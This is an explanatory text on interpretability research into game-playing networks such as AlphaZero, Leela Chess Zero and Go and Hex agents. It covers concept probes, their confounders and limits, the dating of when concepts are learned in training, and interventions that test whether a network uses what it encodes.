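Suppose White has a rook on d1 or e1, Black has a queen on d5 or e5, and no other pieces matter. White can take the queen if the two pieces are on the same file. A probe on the raw input gives each of the four placements a weight: r_d and r_e for the rook, and q_d and q_e for the queen. The probe is correct only if r_d + q_d and r_e + q_e are above some threshold and r_d + q_e and r_e + q_d are below it. But the first two sums have the same total as the last two, so no weights work.

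If a network computes an activation that is positive only when a rook attacks a queen, the probe needs little more than that activation. McGrath and colleagues compare this with an encrypted picture, which contains the same information as the original but is far harder for people to use.

AlphaZero's network needs several layers to compute some concepts because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. A bishop's attack along a whole diagonal therefore takes more layers to compute than an attack from two squares away. Probe scores that rise over the early layers are consistent with this.

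### What the probes found in AlphaZero

The probes predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards, in networks that had trained for at least 64,000 steps. This surprised the team, since nobody had trained AlphaZero to agree with Stockfish. The result is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it may appear, because AlphaZero's value head has to estimate who is winning, and any two good estimates will often agree even if they are based on different ideas.

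The narrower concepts are more informative. Probes predicted well whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen, and their scores rose over the early layers. Scores for mate threats kept rising through the whole network. Detecting a mate threat requires considering what the opponent could do next, so the team concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without search.

Many pawn concepts gave weak results. One was the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop, which matters to human players because such pawns block the bishop. A few concepts scored near zero at every layer. AlphaZero may not use these concepts, but the penalty could also explain the weak results. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe for a pawn concept may need more activations than the penalty allows.

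In well-trained networks, the probe scores for Stockfish's versions of threats, material and imbalance peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. (Imbalance rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight.) By the last layer, the only one that feeds the two heads, the probes could not recover imbalance at all. The network may have used this information for something else and then dropped it, or it may have kept it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. Probe scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Testing only the last layer would have missed concepts that were easy to find earlier.

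For most concepts, the scores levelled off by about layer 10. The team took this to mean that the remaining ten layers, about half of the network, either choose moves or compute things that were not on their long list of concepts.

AlphaZero's network isn't public, so outsiders can't check these results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the tests on Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine that volunteers trained by AlphaZero's method. They chose networks with the same design as AlphaZero's and tested eight concepts, along with random labels. The results closely resembled the originals. One of the eight concepts was doubled pawns, which the early layers represented more strongly than the later ones. Leela isn't AlphaZero, but this finding counts against the suggestion, based on AlphaZero's games, that a network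 of this type might lack the concept of doubled pawns.

### What the largest errors had in common

Because the probes were never perfect, the team also checked whether their errors followed a pattern. For the probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network, they examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

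The team attributes this to how the two programs search. If Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture, Stockfish's formula counts Black as a queen ahead. This does little harm to Stockfish's play because its search follows a series of captures further before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture when it evaluates the position. The probe was meant to predict Stockfish's score, but because it used the network's activations, its predictions also accounted for the recapture.

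According to McGrath and colleagues, this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff. That makes a lucky find less likely. But 12 positions is a small sample, and the team worked out the explanation after seeing them. A stronger test would be to collect many positions from the middle of queen exchanges and check whether the probe errs in the same direction.

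The analysis also shows that a probe's name can mislead. A probe "for Stockfish's total score" picks up whatever in the activations correlates with that score, which here included something Stockfish's formula leaves out.

### Where the labels come from

A probe can only find concepts for which someone has supplied labels, and the choice of labels can determine the result. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) describes an early example involving Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first recovered the state of the board from the model's activations with a more complex, nonlinear probe. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then showed that a linear probe was enough for the same network if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" rather than "black" and "white". McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by defining their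 chess concepts from the point of view of the player to move, which is also how AlphaZero's input presents the board.

Go has no equivalent of Stockfish's formula to supply the labels, and ideas such as influence are very hard to write as code. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein instead used the words of human players for labels. They collected 9,524 games on the full-size board, with 458,182 comments, from the Go Teaching Ladder, a website where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move.

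They recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained and fitted probes to predict those terms from the position. As a control, they did the same for 60 ordinary words, such as "the" and "hope". They also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board.

The researchers tested two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and played like a fairly strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero that learned by self-play. They scored each probe by the chance that it gives a higher value to a random position whose comment contains the word than to one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For each word, they reported the score from the best layer.

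| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| wall | stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |
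| opponents | control word | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Overall, the probes predicted Go terms significantly better than control words, and did better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained copy. The two networks' scores for the words had a correlation of 0.97. Tomlin and colleagues concluded that both networks encode the concepts behind the terms to a meaningful degree.

However, the scores depend heavily on how people write comments. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because both players can see it. The probe for the word "atari" scored only 0.69, even though the imitation network's input included the number of empty points next to each group, which is the information needed to spot one. Labels taken from the board gave much higher scores, averaging 0.96 and 0.98 for the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the Go terms. A low score for a word like "sente" may therefore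 reflect the reviewers' habits more than a concept missing from the network.

High scores can also mislead. A probe may only need to detect that the board is nearly empty to predict "fuseki". The control word "opponents" scored higher than almost every Go term, which Tomlin and colleagues attribute to the fact that it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts.

Patterns on the board were easiest to predict from the networks' early layers, and reviewers' words from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues infer that the words correspond to more abstract features. This is plausible, because a reviewer tends to mention a wall when it matters to the game, and a network needs more computation to judge whether it matters than to find four stones in a row.

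### Confounders

A probe may respond to something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. Testing on unseen positions doesn't solve this problem if the two also occur together in those positions. McGrath and colleagues accept that their scores can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it.

One way to test for a concept is to use pairs of positions that are nearly identical but differ in that concept. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, did this with LoGos, a language model trained to recommend and explain Go moves. They first trained it further on the Go Teaching Ladder comments, with added labels that a program computed from the board. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that a given move is an atari in only one of them. The model answered correctly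 for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it called the move an atari both times.

On ordinary moves that were not atari, the same model answered correctly about 90% of the time. It had probably learned to react to groups with few empty neighbouring points without checking that exactly one was left. Chen and colleagues tested the model's answers, not its activations, but the same design would suit probes. A probe that detects the concept should change its prediction when the stone moves.

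Another remedy is to change the activations and see whether the network's play changes, which a later section covers. Without such a test, a probe's score is also a poor guide to how much a concept matters. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, studied the neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use for evaluation. Their probes predicted almost equally well whether only one player had a pair of bishops and whether only one had a pair of knights. They then retrained the network without one type of position or the other. Removing the bishop positions lowered its rating by about 22 Elo points, and removing the knight positions lowered it by about 10. Subtracting the score of an untrained network, the standard control, did not make the probes a better guide to importance.

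### What the sparsity penalty hides

The penalty that keeps a probe simple can also stop it from finding information the network contains. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a capturable queen with a positive activation on the queen's own square. A complete probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares. A penalised probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so miss threats to queens on other squares.

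This happened in their results on material. The probes could predict each side's material from the raw input, but could not predict the difference between the two sides until the network had trained. The difference is one weighted sum minus another, so a probe with no penalty could have calculated it exactly from the input. The rise in the score shows that training produced a more compact representation of the difference, but not that a linear probe couldn't have calculated it before.

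The penalty also makes it risky to interpret the particular activations that a probe uses. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a study of language models, points out that an L1 penalty chooses more or less arbitrarily among activations that carry nearly the same signal. Another probe could use different activations and predict the concept equally well.

Even without a sparsity penalty, a linear probe can miss information. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a small network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it almost perfectly. Since the rebuilt board showed whether White had a queen, the 32 numbers must have contained that fact. But as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting it, while a small neural network used as a probe did not. Hammersborg and Strümke's *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable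 Concepts* (2022) notes that nothing guarantees a network will store its knowledge in linear form.

*Excess Separability* (2026) sums up the usual view that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. More complex probes have the opposite weakness, because they can succeed by learning to compute the concept themselves. Researchers have not agreed on how complex a probe should be.

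### Concepts that include a judgement

Some of Stockfish's functions combine facts about a position with value judgments. Its threats score, for example, depends on which pieces are under attack and how much each attack is worth. Probes trained on AlphaZero's activations predicted this score fairly poorly, although they did well on specific threats such as queen captures. The network may detect the same threats as Stockfish but weight them differently, or it may spread the information over too many activations for a sparse probe to recover.

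Grandmasters might also disagree with each other, and with Stockfish, about king safety. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would have given different "correct" answers. A low score on a concept like this could mean that AlphaZero lacks the concept, or that it evaluates king safety differently from Stockfish's programmers, who were writing for a weaker program.

### Positions unlike the training games

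McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from the same archive they had used to fit them, so even probes that scored high might still fail in unusual positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* using Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The rules and strategic ideas stay largely the same, but memorised openings become useless.

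They studied a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, rather than AlphaZero. The network has 270 million parameters and plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but it plays much worse in Chess960. They tested it for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (knights that pawns protect deep in enemy territory). The labelled positions for ordinary chess came from an existing test suite. For Chess960, strong players picked and labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept.

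In ordinary chess, Lomasov and colleagues' best probe reached about 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had dropped to between 50% and 65%. On the scale that McGrath and colleagues used, this is a drop from 0.70 to between 0 and 0.30. Accuracy also fell when Lomasov and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts.

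They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts, and that its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They describe the drop on Chess960 as 10–20%, but the results they list show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, so most of what the probes had found carried over to the shuffled positions. Some of the loss may also come from the probes themselves, since a probe fitted to ordinary positions can rely on features that usually accompany a concept there but are missing in Chess960, even if the network represents the concept in both.

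The decline in the deeper layers could have other explanations too. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a probe, and its accuracy also declined with depth. But it did worse than the linear probes everywhere, even though it received more of the network's activations. The most likely reason is that the study had too few labelled positions to fit it properly. If so, its results can't show that the information was missing from the deeper layers.

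A network can also be tested by having it play from unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar transformer of the same size to copy Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess. It chose a legal move 96% of the time when given starting positions from Chess960, which it had never seen. Its choice was among Stockfish's top three moves in 52% of these positions, compared with 79% in ordinary ones. A network that had only memorised familiar positions would probably have done worse, but the drop is large enough that some of this network's skill must depend on familiar positions.

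## How to date when a concept was learned

A probe fitted to the finished network can show that the network represents a concept, but not when the network learned it. McGrath and colleagues had copies of the network from every stage of training, so they could repeat the test on earlier versions and look for when each concept appeared. They also tracked which concepts predicted the value head's output and which opening moves the policy head favoured, and they used Kramnik's judgments of games between checkpoints. These methods give broadly the same order of learning, with material first and king safety later, but their dates match much less closely.

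### Reading a what–when–where plot

For each concept, the team fitted a new probe at every layer of each checkpoint they examined and put all the scores in one plot. They call it a what–when–where plot: what the concept is, when in training it appears, and where in the network. The published plots are surfaces, but a table holds the same information. The scores in this one are invented:

| Layer | 0 steps | 16,000 steps | 32,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
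|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Each row shows when the concept became detectable at one layer, and each column shows the first layer where a probe could detect it at one checkpoint. The input row never changes because the input doesn't depend on the network's weights. The column for 0 steps comes from the untrained network. These are two of the controls from the previous section, so a score well above both must be due to training. In this example, training makes the concept detectable between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and the network has finished computing it by layer 10.

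In many of their plots, McGrath and colleagues found that scores stayed low at every layer until about 32,000 steps. After that, scores rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10. The jump came 3.2% of the way through training, when the network had processed about 131 million positions, counting repeats. At the average pace of the original AlphaZero run, 32,000 steps would have taken about 25 minutes.

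DeepMind (2018) reports that in the original run AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training, which would be about 310,000 steps at a steady pace. Most of the dates in this section are earlier, from when the network was learning things chess players already knew. They do little to explain what later made AlphaZero stronger than Stockfish.

The dates are probably less precise than they look. Many of them (2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000) are a thousand times a power of two, which suggests that the team mostly compared checkpoints at doubling intervals. If so, a concept first detected at 32,000 steps could have been learned at any time between 16,000 and 32,000.

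A concept can also fade during training, which a study of only the final checkpoint would miss. Probes for Stockfish's material score became less accurate in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps, and the scores for its threats function also rose and then fell. Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, describes AlphaZero as matching Stockfish's evaluation of material more and more closely and then diverging from it.

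The choice of test positions may make some concepts seem to be learned later than they were. The positions all came from human games, but a network at 8,000 steps had trained only on games between very weak versions of itself. Those games would have produced many chaotic positions that people rarely reach. A low score at that stage could mean that the network lacked the concept, or that it had a rough version that worked only on positions like those in its training games.

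### Which concepts predict the value head's output

A probe can find a concept that has no effect on the network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the value head's output directly from human concepts, using this formula:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

- c is the list of concept values for a position, such as how many more knights one side has.
- w is the list of weights, one for each concept, and b is a constant.
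- tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the range of the value head.
- v̂ is the resulting estimate of the value head's output, v.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" uses value regression to predict the network's evaluation, v, from a set of weighted concepts. For each checkpoint, it fits the weights that minimize the average absolute error, |v̂ − v|, over 100,000 positions, where v̂ is the prediction. The method ignores the network's activations. A large weight means that the concept helps to predict the network's evaluation.

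The researchers first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and left out positions where both sides had the same pieces. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight (invented numbers). A player who is a knight ahead and two pawns behind would get a value of tanh(0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.20. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives the familiar scale in pawns, so this knight is worth three. The textbook values are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. By 128,000 training steps, the scaled weights had come close to these values.

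The team then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, space and threats. They divided each by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between positions, to make the weights comparable. In the untrained network, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from 32,000, when the probe scores for these concepts also jumped. Later in training, the weight for material fell somewhat as those for king safety and mobility rose.

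Imbalance received a small weight at 32,000 steps, but that weight soon fell back to about zero. This fits the earlier finding that probes could recover imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that the value head makes little direct use of imbalance.

Interpreting the weights takes some care because the six concepts overlap. A player with extra pieces usually has more possible moves, so weight can often shift from material to mobility without making the formula's predictions much worse. All the weights would also grow if the value head merely became more confident and gave evaluations further from zero. This might account for part of the general growth after 32,000 steps, but it can't explain why material's weight fell while others rose.

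The date also depends on what counts as learning. Material has a significant weight at 2,000 steps, but McGrath and colleagues say the network largely learned its importance between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and the piece values settled only by 128,000. Their preprint dates the influence of material from about 16,000 steps and places space late in training, whereas the journal version puts space among the first two concepts. The two versions may use different standards, since a weight can be statistically different from zero and still too small to matter. Material comes early by any of these standards, but the early date for space is much less certain.

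### From random first moves to standard openings

Researchers can use the policy head's opening moves to date what the network learned without probes or labels. The untrained network gave White's 20 legal first moves roughly equal prior probabilities, which barely changed for the first 25,000 steps. The network then adopted the two most popular human first moves, 1.d4 and 1.e4, which advance the queen's pawn and the king's pawn two squares. The switch to 1.e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run.

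Black has 20 possible replies to 1.e4, of which four (c5, c6, e5 and e6) are the classical choices. In the same period, their combined share of the prior rose from 20%, the level expected by chance, to 80% by about 60,000 steps. After 1.e4 e5, the network briefly favoured both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4. It spent the rest of training refining its openings.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts, especially material and mobility. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that those concepts were the cause. The checkpoint at 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the one at 16,000, so almost everything about the network's play must have been improving at once.

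The team also compared the network with five centuries of human games by calculating the entropy of the first move:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each first move. Entropy is 0 bits if one move has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits if all 20 moves are equally likely.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's prior | 4.32 bits (untrained) | 2.86 bits (1 million steps, average over runs) |
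| Recorded human games | 0.33 bits (1400–1800) | 1.87 bits (top-level play, end of the 20th century) |

An entropy of 0.33 bits is roughly what you get if 94% of players open with one move and 6% with another. In the early records the favourite was 1.e4, and alternatives such as 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 became common much later. By the end of the 20th century, the first move was as hard to predict as a choice between three or four equally likely moves. AlphaZero went from 20 options to the equivalent of about seven. Its three runs narrowed to a similar degree, ending at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits.

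In a ChessBase article (2021), Andrei Kapishnikov, one of the study's lead authors, calls this a flipped picture because people began with one move and added others, while AlphaZero began with all of them and discarded the bad ones. The contrast is real, but it partly reflects what each record contains. The human archive holds the games of fairly expert players who had learned from one another, and has no equivalent of AlphaZero's first 25,000 steps, when the network played worse than a beginner. A record of how individual children choose their first moves might look more like AlphaZero's.

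The final entropies aren't fully comparable either. The human figure covers a population of players with different tastes, while the AlphaZero figure covers the prior of one network at a time. AlphaZero's self-play also used quick games with added randomness to encourage exploration. Training the priors to match the resulting searches likely leaves some probability on moves the program doesn't favor. For the same reason, the team advises against reading too much into the network's late preference for 1.d4.

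### Four training runs and one opening

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random weights, which shows how much of its development was due to chance. Their clearest example is the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Black's two main replies are the pawn move 3…a6 and 3…Nf6, the Berlin Defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, and Doggers notes that it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully in the 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good.

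| Training run | 3…Nf6 (Berlin) | 3…a6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

After a million steps, these priors strongly favored the Berlin in two runs and 3…a6 in the other two. In a run that the team followed in detail, the Berlin took over after about 100,000 steps. Since two networks of the same design settled on the older move, it is hard to defend the conclusion from that run alone that AlphaZero quickly discovered what took human players decades.

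The search rule may explain why each network comes to strongly prefer one move over another of nearly equal value, though this is a conjecture. If two moves have the same average evaluation, the search divides visits between them roughly in proportion to their priors. Training then adjusts the priors to match the visit shares, which leaves them about where they were. Nothing in this cycle pulls the split back towards 50–50, so a small early lead, perhaps from a few lucky games, can persist or grow.

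A strong prior isn't always a sign of knowledge. In one run, the network gave the Berlin a prior of 92.8%, but this doesn't show that it had found a flaw in 3…a6, because another network gave 3…a6 a prior of 89.2%.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

The team also asked Kramnik to compare checkpoints by studying their games. They took four from a single run, at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and generated 100 games between each checkpoint and the next. Kramnik wrote his assessments before seeing the study's other results.

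Kramnik found that the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely. It misjudged complicated exchanges and lost games because it ended up with fewer pieces. The 32,000-step version evaluated material soundly and exploited these mistakes, winning all 100 games.

The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety in positions where the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. Kramnik also thought the stronger version was somewhat better at everything.

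Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the main difference was again in king safety. The later version predicted more accurately which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended accurately and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in endgames and in quieter, positional play.

The published score for this last match contains an error. It gives the 128,000-step version 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to 80 games instead of 100, and the preprint has no score that would correct it. One wrong digit could explain the error, since 72 wins, for example, would bring the total to 100. The later version was still the stronger one, because even if it had lost all 20 missing games, it would have scored 62 points out of 100.

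Kramnik's reading of the games agrees well with the value regression, in which material also matters before king safety. It is partly independent evidence, because Kramnik studied games while the regression used evaluations of fixed positions. However, all the games came from one training run, and Kramnik, a co-author who knew the order in which people usually learn chess, may have been quicker to notice differences that fitted it.

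Kramnik also had the impression that tactical skill came before positional skill. The team tested this by having checkpoints play from two sets of openings. According to Doggers, the positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined, and the tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian. The results gave some circumstantial support, but the researchers said that establishing the order would take more work.

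### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and late ladders

The best-known timeline for Go comes from self-play games. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues searched the games from the three-day training run for joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have worked out over centuries. They recorded when five human joseki first appeared and which corner sequence was most common at different stages of training.

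After 10 hours of training, the corner move AlphaGo Zero played most often was a weak one. At 47 hours it was a form of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also played, but the program later switched to a new variation. Similarly, the chess network first approached Stockfish's evaluation of material and then diverged from it.

The time when a corner sequence became the most common in AlphaGo Zero's games is better evidence of when the program learned it than the time when it first appeared. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, many of the early ones nearly random, so a short sequence could appear by accident long before the program learned to favour it. A sequence is unlikely to become the most common by accident.

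The paper also describes sample games from three stages. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory, influence and "life and death" (whether a group of stones can be made safe from capture). A game from 70 hours was balanced, with several fights, and ended in a half-point win. These are expert impressions of single games, so they are weaker evidence than Kramnik's comparison of hundreds of games.

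Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than other basic ideas, although teachers explain them to beginners in their first lessons. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group that the defender keeps extending by one stone. The attacker wins if the path across the board is clear, but the group escapes if one of the defender's stones stands in the way.

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo, the replication that Tomlin and colleagues probed, trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, reached superhuman strength and beat professional players. Yet it often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). AlphaGo Zero's late learning of ladders therefore doesn't seem specific to one run, and a program of this kind can become superhuman before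 it has fully learned them.

Ladders are probably hard for these networks because it takes many layers to connect a threatened group with a stone on the far side of the board. Search doesn't help much early in training, because it has to follow one exact line for dozens of moves and a barely trained policy head gives it little guidance. People find ladders easy because they can learn a short rule (follow the diagonal and see whether a stone blocks it) and apply it at any length.

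### Whether there is a natural order

Nenad Tomašev, who co-wrote the chess study, told Doggers that he had wondered whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. AlphaZero can be retrained many times, and Tomašev compared it to a "Petri dish" for this question. He said there was some stability between runs, but training sometimes went a little differently and ended with different openings.

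The best evidence that concepts are learned in a natural order is that AlphaZero learned material before king safety and mobility. This order appeared in the value regression, which combined three training runs, and Kramnik saw it in AlphaZero's games. Human beginners also start by counting pieces. AlphaGo Zero's early focus on capturing stones may be the Go equivalent.

This order could follow from how games between weak players are decided. An exposed king does little harm against an opponent who can't organise an attack, but an extra queen helps even a player who moves almost at random. In self-play, the network's opponent is always about as good as the network, so king safety starts to predict results only once the network can attack. Human beginners mostly play other beginners, so the same reasoning applies to them. If this is right, the shared order comes from the game and the standard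 of play, and isn't evidence that the network and people learn in similar ways.

A concept's simplicity also affects when it is learned. Each side's material is a weighted sum of the input, whereas mobility depends on which squares each piece can reach. Ladders show that "simple" means different things for a person and for a network, so the order in which humans learn concepts is a poor guide wherever people rely on a rule they can state in words. The evidence on openings doesn't favour any single order of learning or final preference. Human players came to use a wider range of openings while AlphaZero's range narrowed, and equally strong networks ended up with opposite preferences.

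### What a date depends on

A date in training steps applies only to one training set-up. McGrath and colleagues note in the preprint that the onset of the concepts depends on the training settings. Programs can also differ greatly in efficiency. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports that KataGo, with a network the same size as ELF OpenGo's, outperformed Leela Zero, a volunteer-trained copy of AlphaGo Zero, by a factor of 10 in efficiency. A concept that appears at 32,000 steps in one system could appear much sooner or later in another, so the order of concepts is more likely to carry over than the step counts.

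Some training histories also depend on other networks. Leela Zero trained at various points on games from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which probably made it learn faster. If a concept had suddenly appeared in Leela Zero at one of those points, it could have come from ELF's games.

The date also depends on the labels and the probe. "King safety" here means Stockfish 8's formula, and a different formula might become predictable earlier or later. The sparsity penalty delays some dates because a penalised probe can find a concept only once the network represents it compactly. The date also applies only to the network, not to search. In the board game Hex, as the next section describes, search found concepts before the network encoded them.

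More training runs would help most with claims about a natural order of learning. The confidence intervals in the value regression came from three runs with three samples each, and samples from the same run share its history. The split over the Ruy Lopez came from four runs, two of which favored the Berlin. That shows both outcomes happen, but it is statistically compatible with a true share for the Berlin of anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A sample this small could easily have missed a rare run that learned king safety before material.

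## How to tell whether the network uses a concept it encodes

A probe can show that the network's activations contain information about a concept, but the network's moves may not depend on that information. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and can't establish cause. Their value regression has the same limit, because it compares concepts with the value head's output without changing either.

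A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose one layer marks every square that a bishop attacks, and later layers use these marks only to find captures. A probe could add up the marks and predict the bishop's mobility almost perfectly, even though no part of the network computes that total or uses it to choose a move.

### Four tests of use

A behavioural test puts the program in a position that it can win only by making the moves the concept calls for, and checks whether it makes them. This requires no access to the network's internals. The other three tests are interventions, which change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output:

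- In activation patching, researchers run the network on two nearly identical positions and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, it depended on information in those activations that differs between the two positions.
- In ablation, they set one component's contribution to zero and measure what the network loses.
- In steering, they add a chosen direction to a layer's activations, or subtract it, to push the output one way or the other.

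According to McGrath and colleagues, interventions are difficult in chess because changing the position usually changes several concepts at once. For example, if a rook attacks a queen that is shielding its own king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Researchers can avoid this by changing the activations directly, but this may create activations that no real position would produce, and the later layers may then produce meaningless results.

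### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

The board game Hex allows unusually clean behavioural tests. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black tries to build an unbroken chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right. Pieces never move, and there are no captures or draws.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a program that another researcher, Jones, had trained by AlphaZero's method to play Hex on a 9×9 board. They chose nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other, so a bridge is as good as a solid link.

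For each pattern, the researchers fitted probes to about 2,500 artificial boards. Some contained the pattern, and in the others its pieces were scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the shapes, and fitted the probes again.

Each pattern also had 100 test boards. In a bridge test, Black's two pieces are already linked to Black's edges, and White's chain is complete except for the two empty cells between those pieces. White plays in one of the cells. Black wins by playing in the other and loses with any other move. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all seven patterns that help a player connect.

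Pass rates on the behavioural tests began to rise about halfway through training, and rose earlier for moves chosen by search than for moves chosen by the policy head alone. Results on the behavioural tests also reached a 5% rise over their starting level before results on the probes did. Lovering and colleagues infer that search finds the concepts first and the network learns them later, as it learns to predict the search's results.

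This order is plausible for a program trained to imitate its own search, but the tests don't show that search uses a concept. These games are nearly over, so search can find the winning reply by trying it out, even if nothing in the network represents a bridge. Lovering and colleagues also point out that in all their tests for the connecting patterns, the opponent is about to complete a chain. A program that had learned only to block such chains might pass many of these tests.

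The remaining two patterns show a player where not to play. One is the dead cell, an empty cell that can't affect the result whichever player fills it. The researchers let the program play against itself from each test position and checked whether it ever filled a cell it should have left alone. At the end of training, it still made such useless moves in about 25% of the tests.

The program may have failed here even though it could recognise dead cells. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so in a won position it didn't favour useful moves over wasted ones. In one such endgame, Black had six moves that brought the win closer, but nearly every available move had a value close to the maximum. The program took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 games played from there. However, the probes scored lower on these two patterns than on the others, so the network may also have represented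 them poorly.

Lovering and colleagues did not test cause and effect inside the network. For instance, they did not show that the program mishandled bridges on the boards where the probe failed to detect them.

### Why later studies use Leela

Interventions require the network itself, and DeepMind published neither AlphaZero's code nor its weights, as *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports. It did describe the method in enough detail for others to build a similar system. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) traces Leela Chess Zero to chess players who wanted to use the new technology and could not. Few researchers could train a comparable network themselves because, as Hammersborg and Strümke note, it takes a great deal of computing power.

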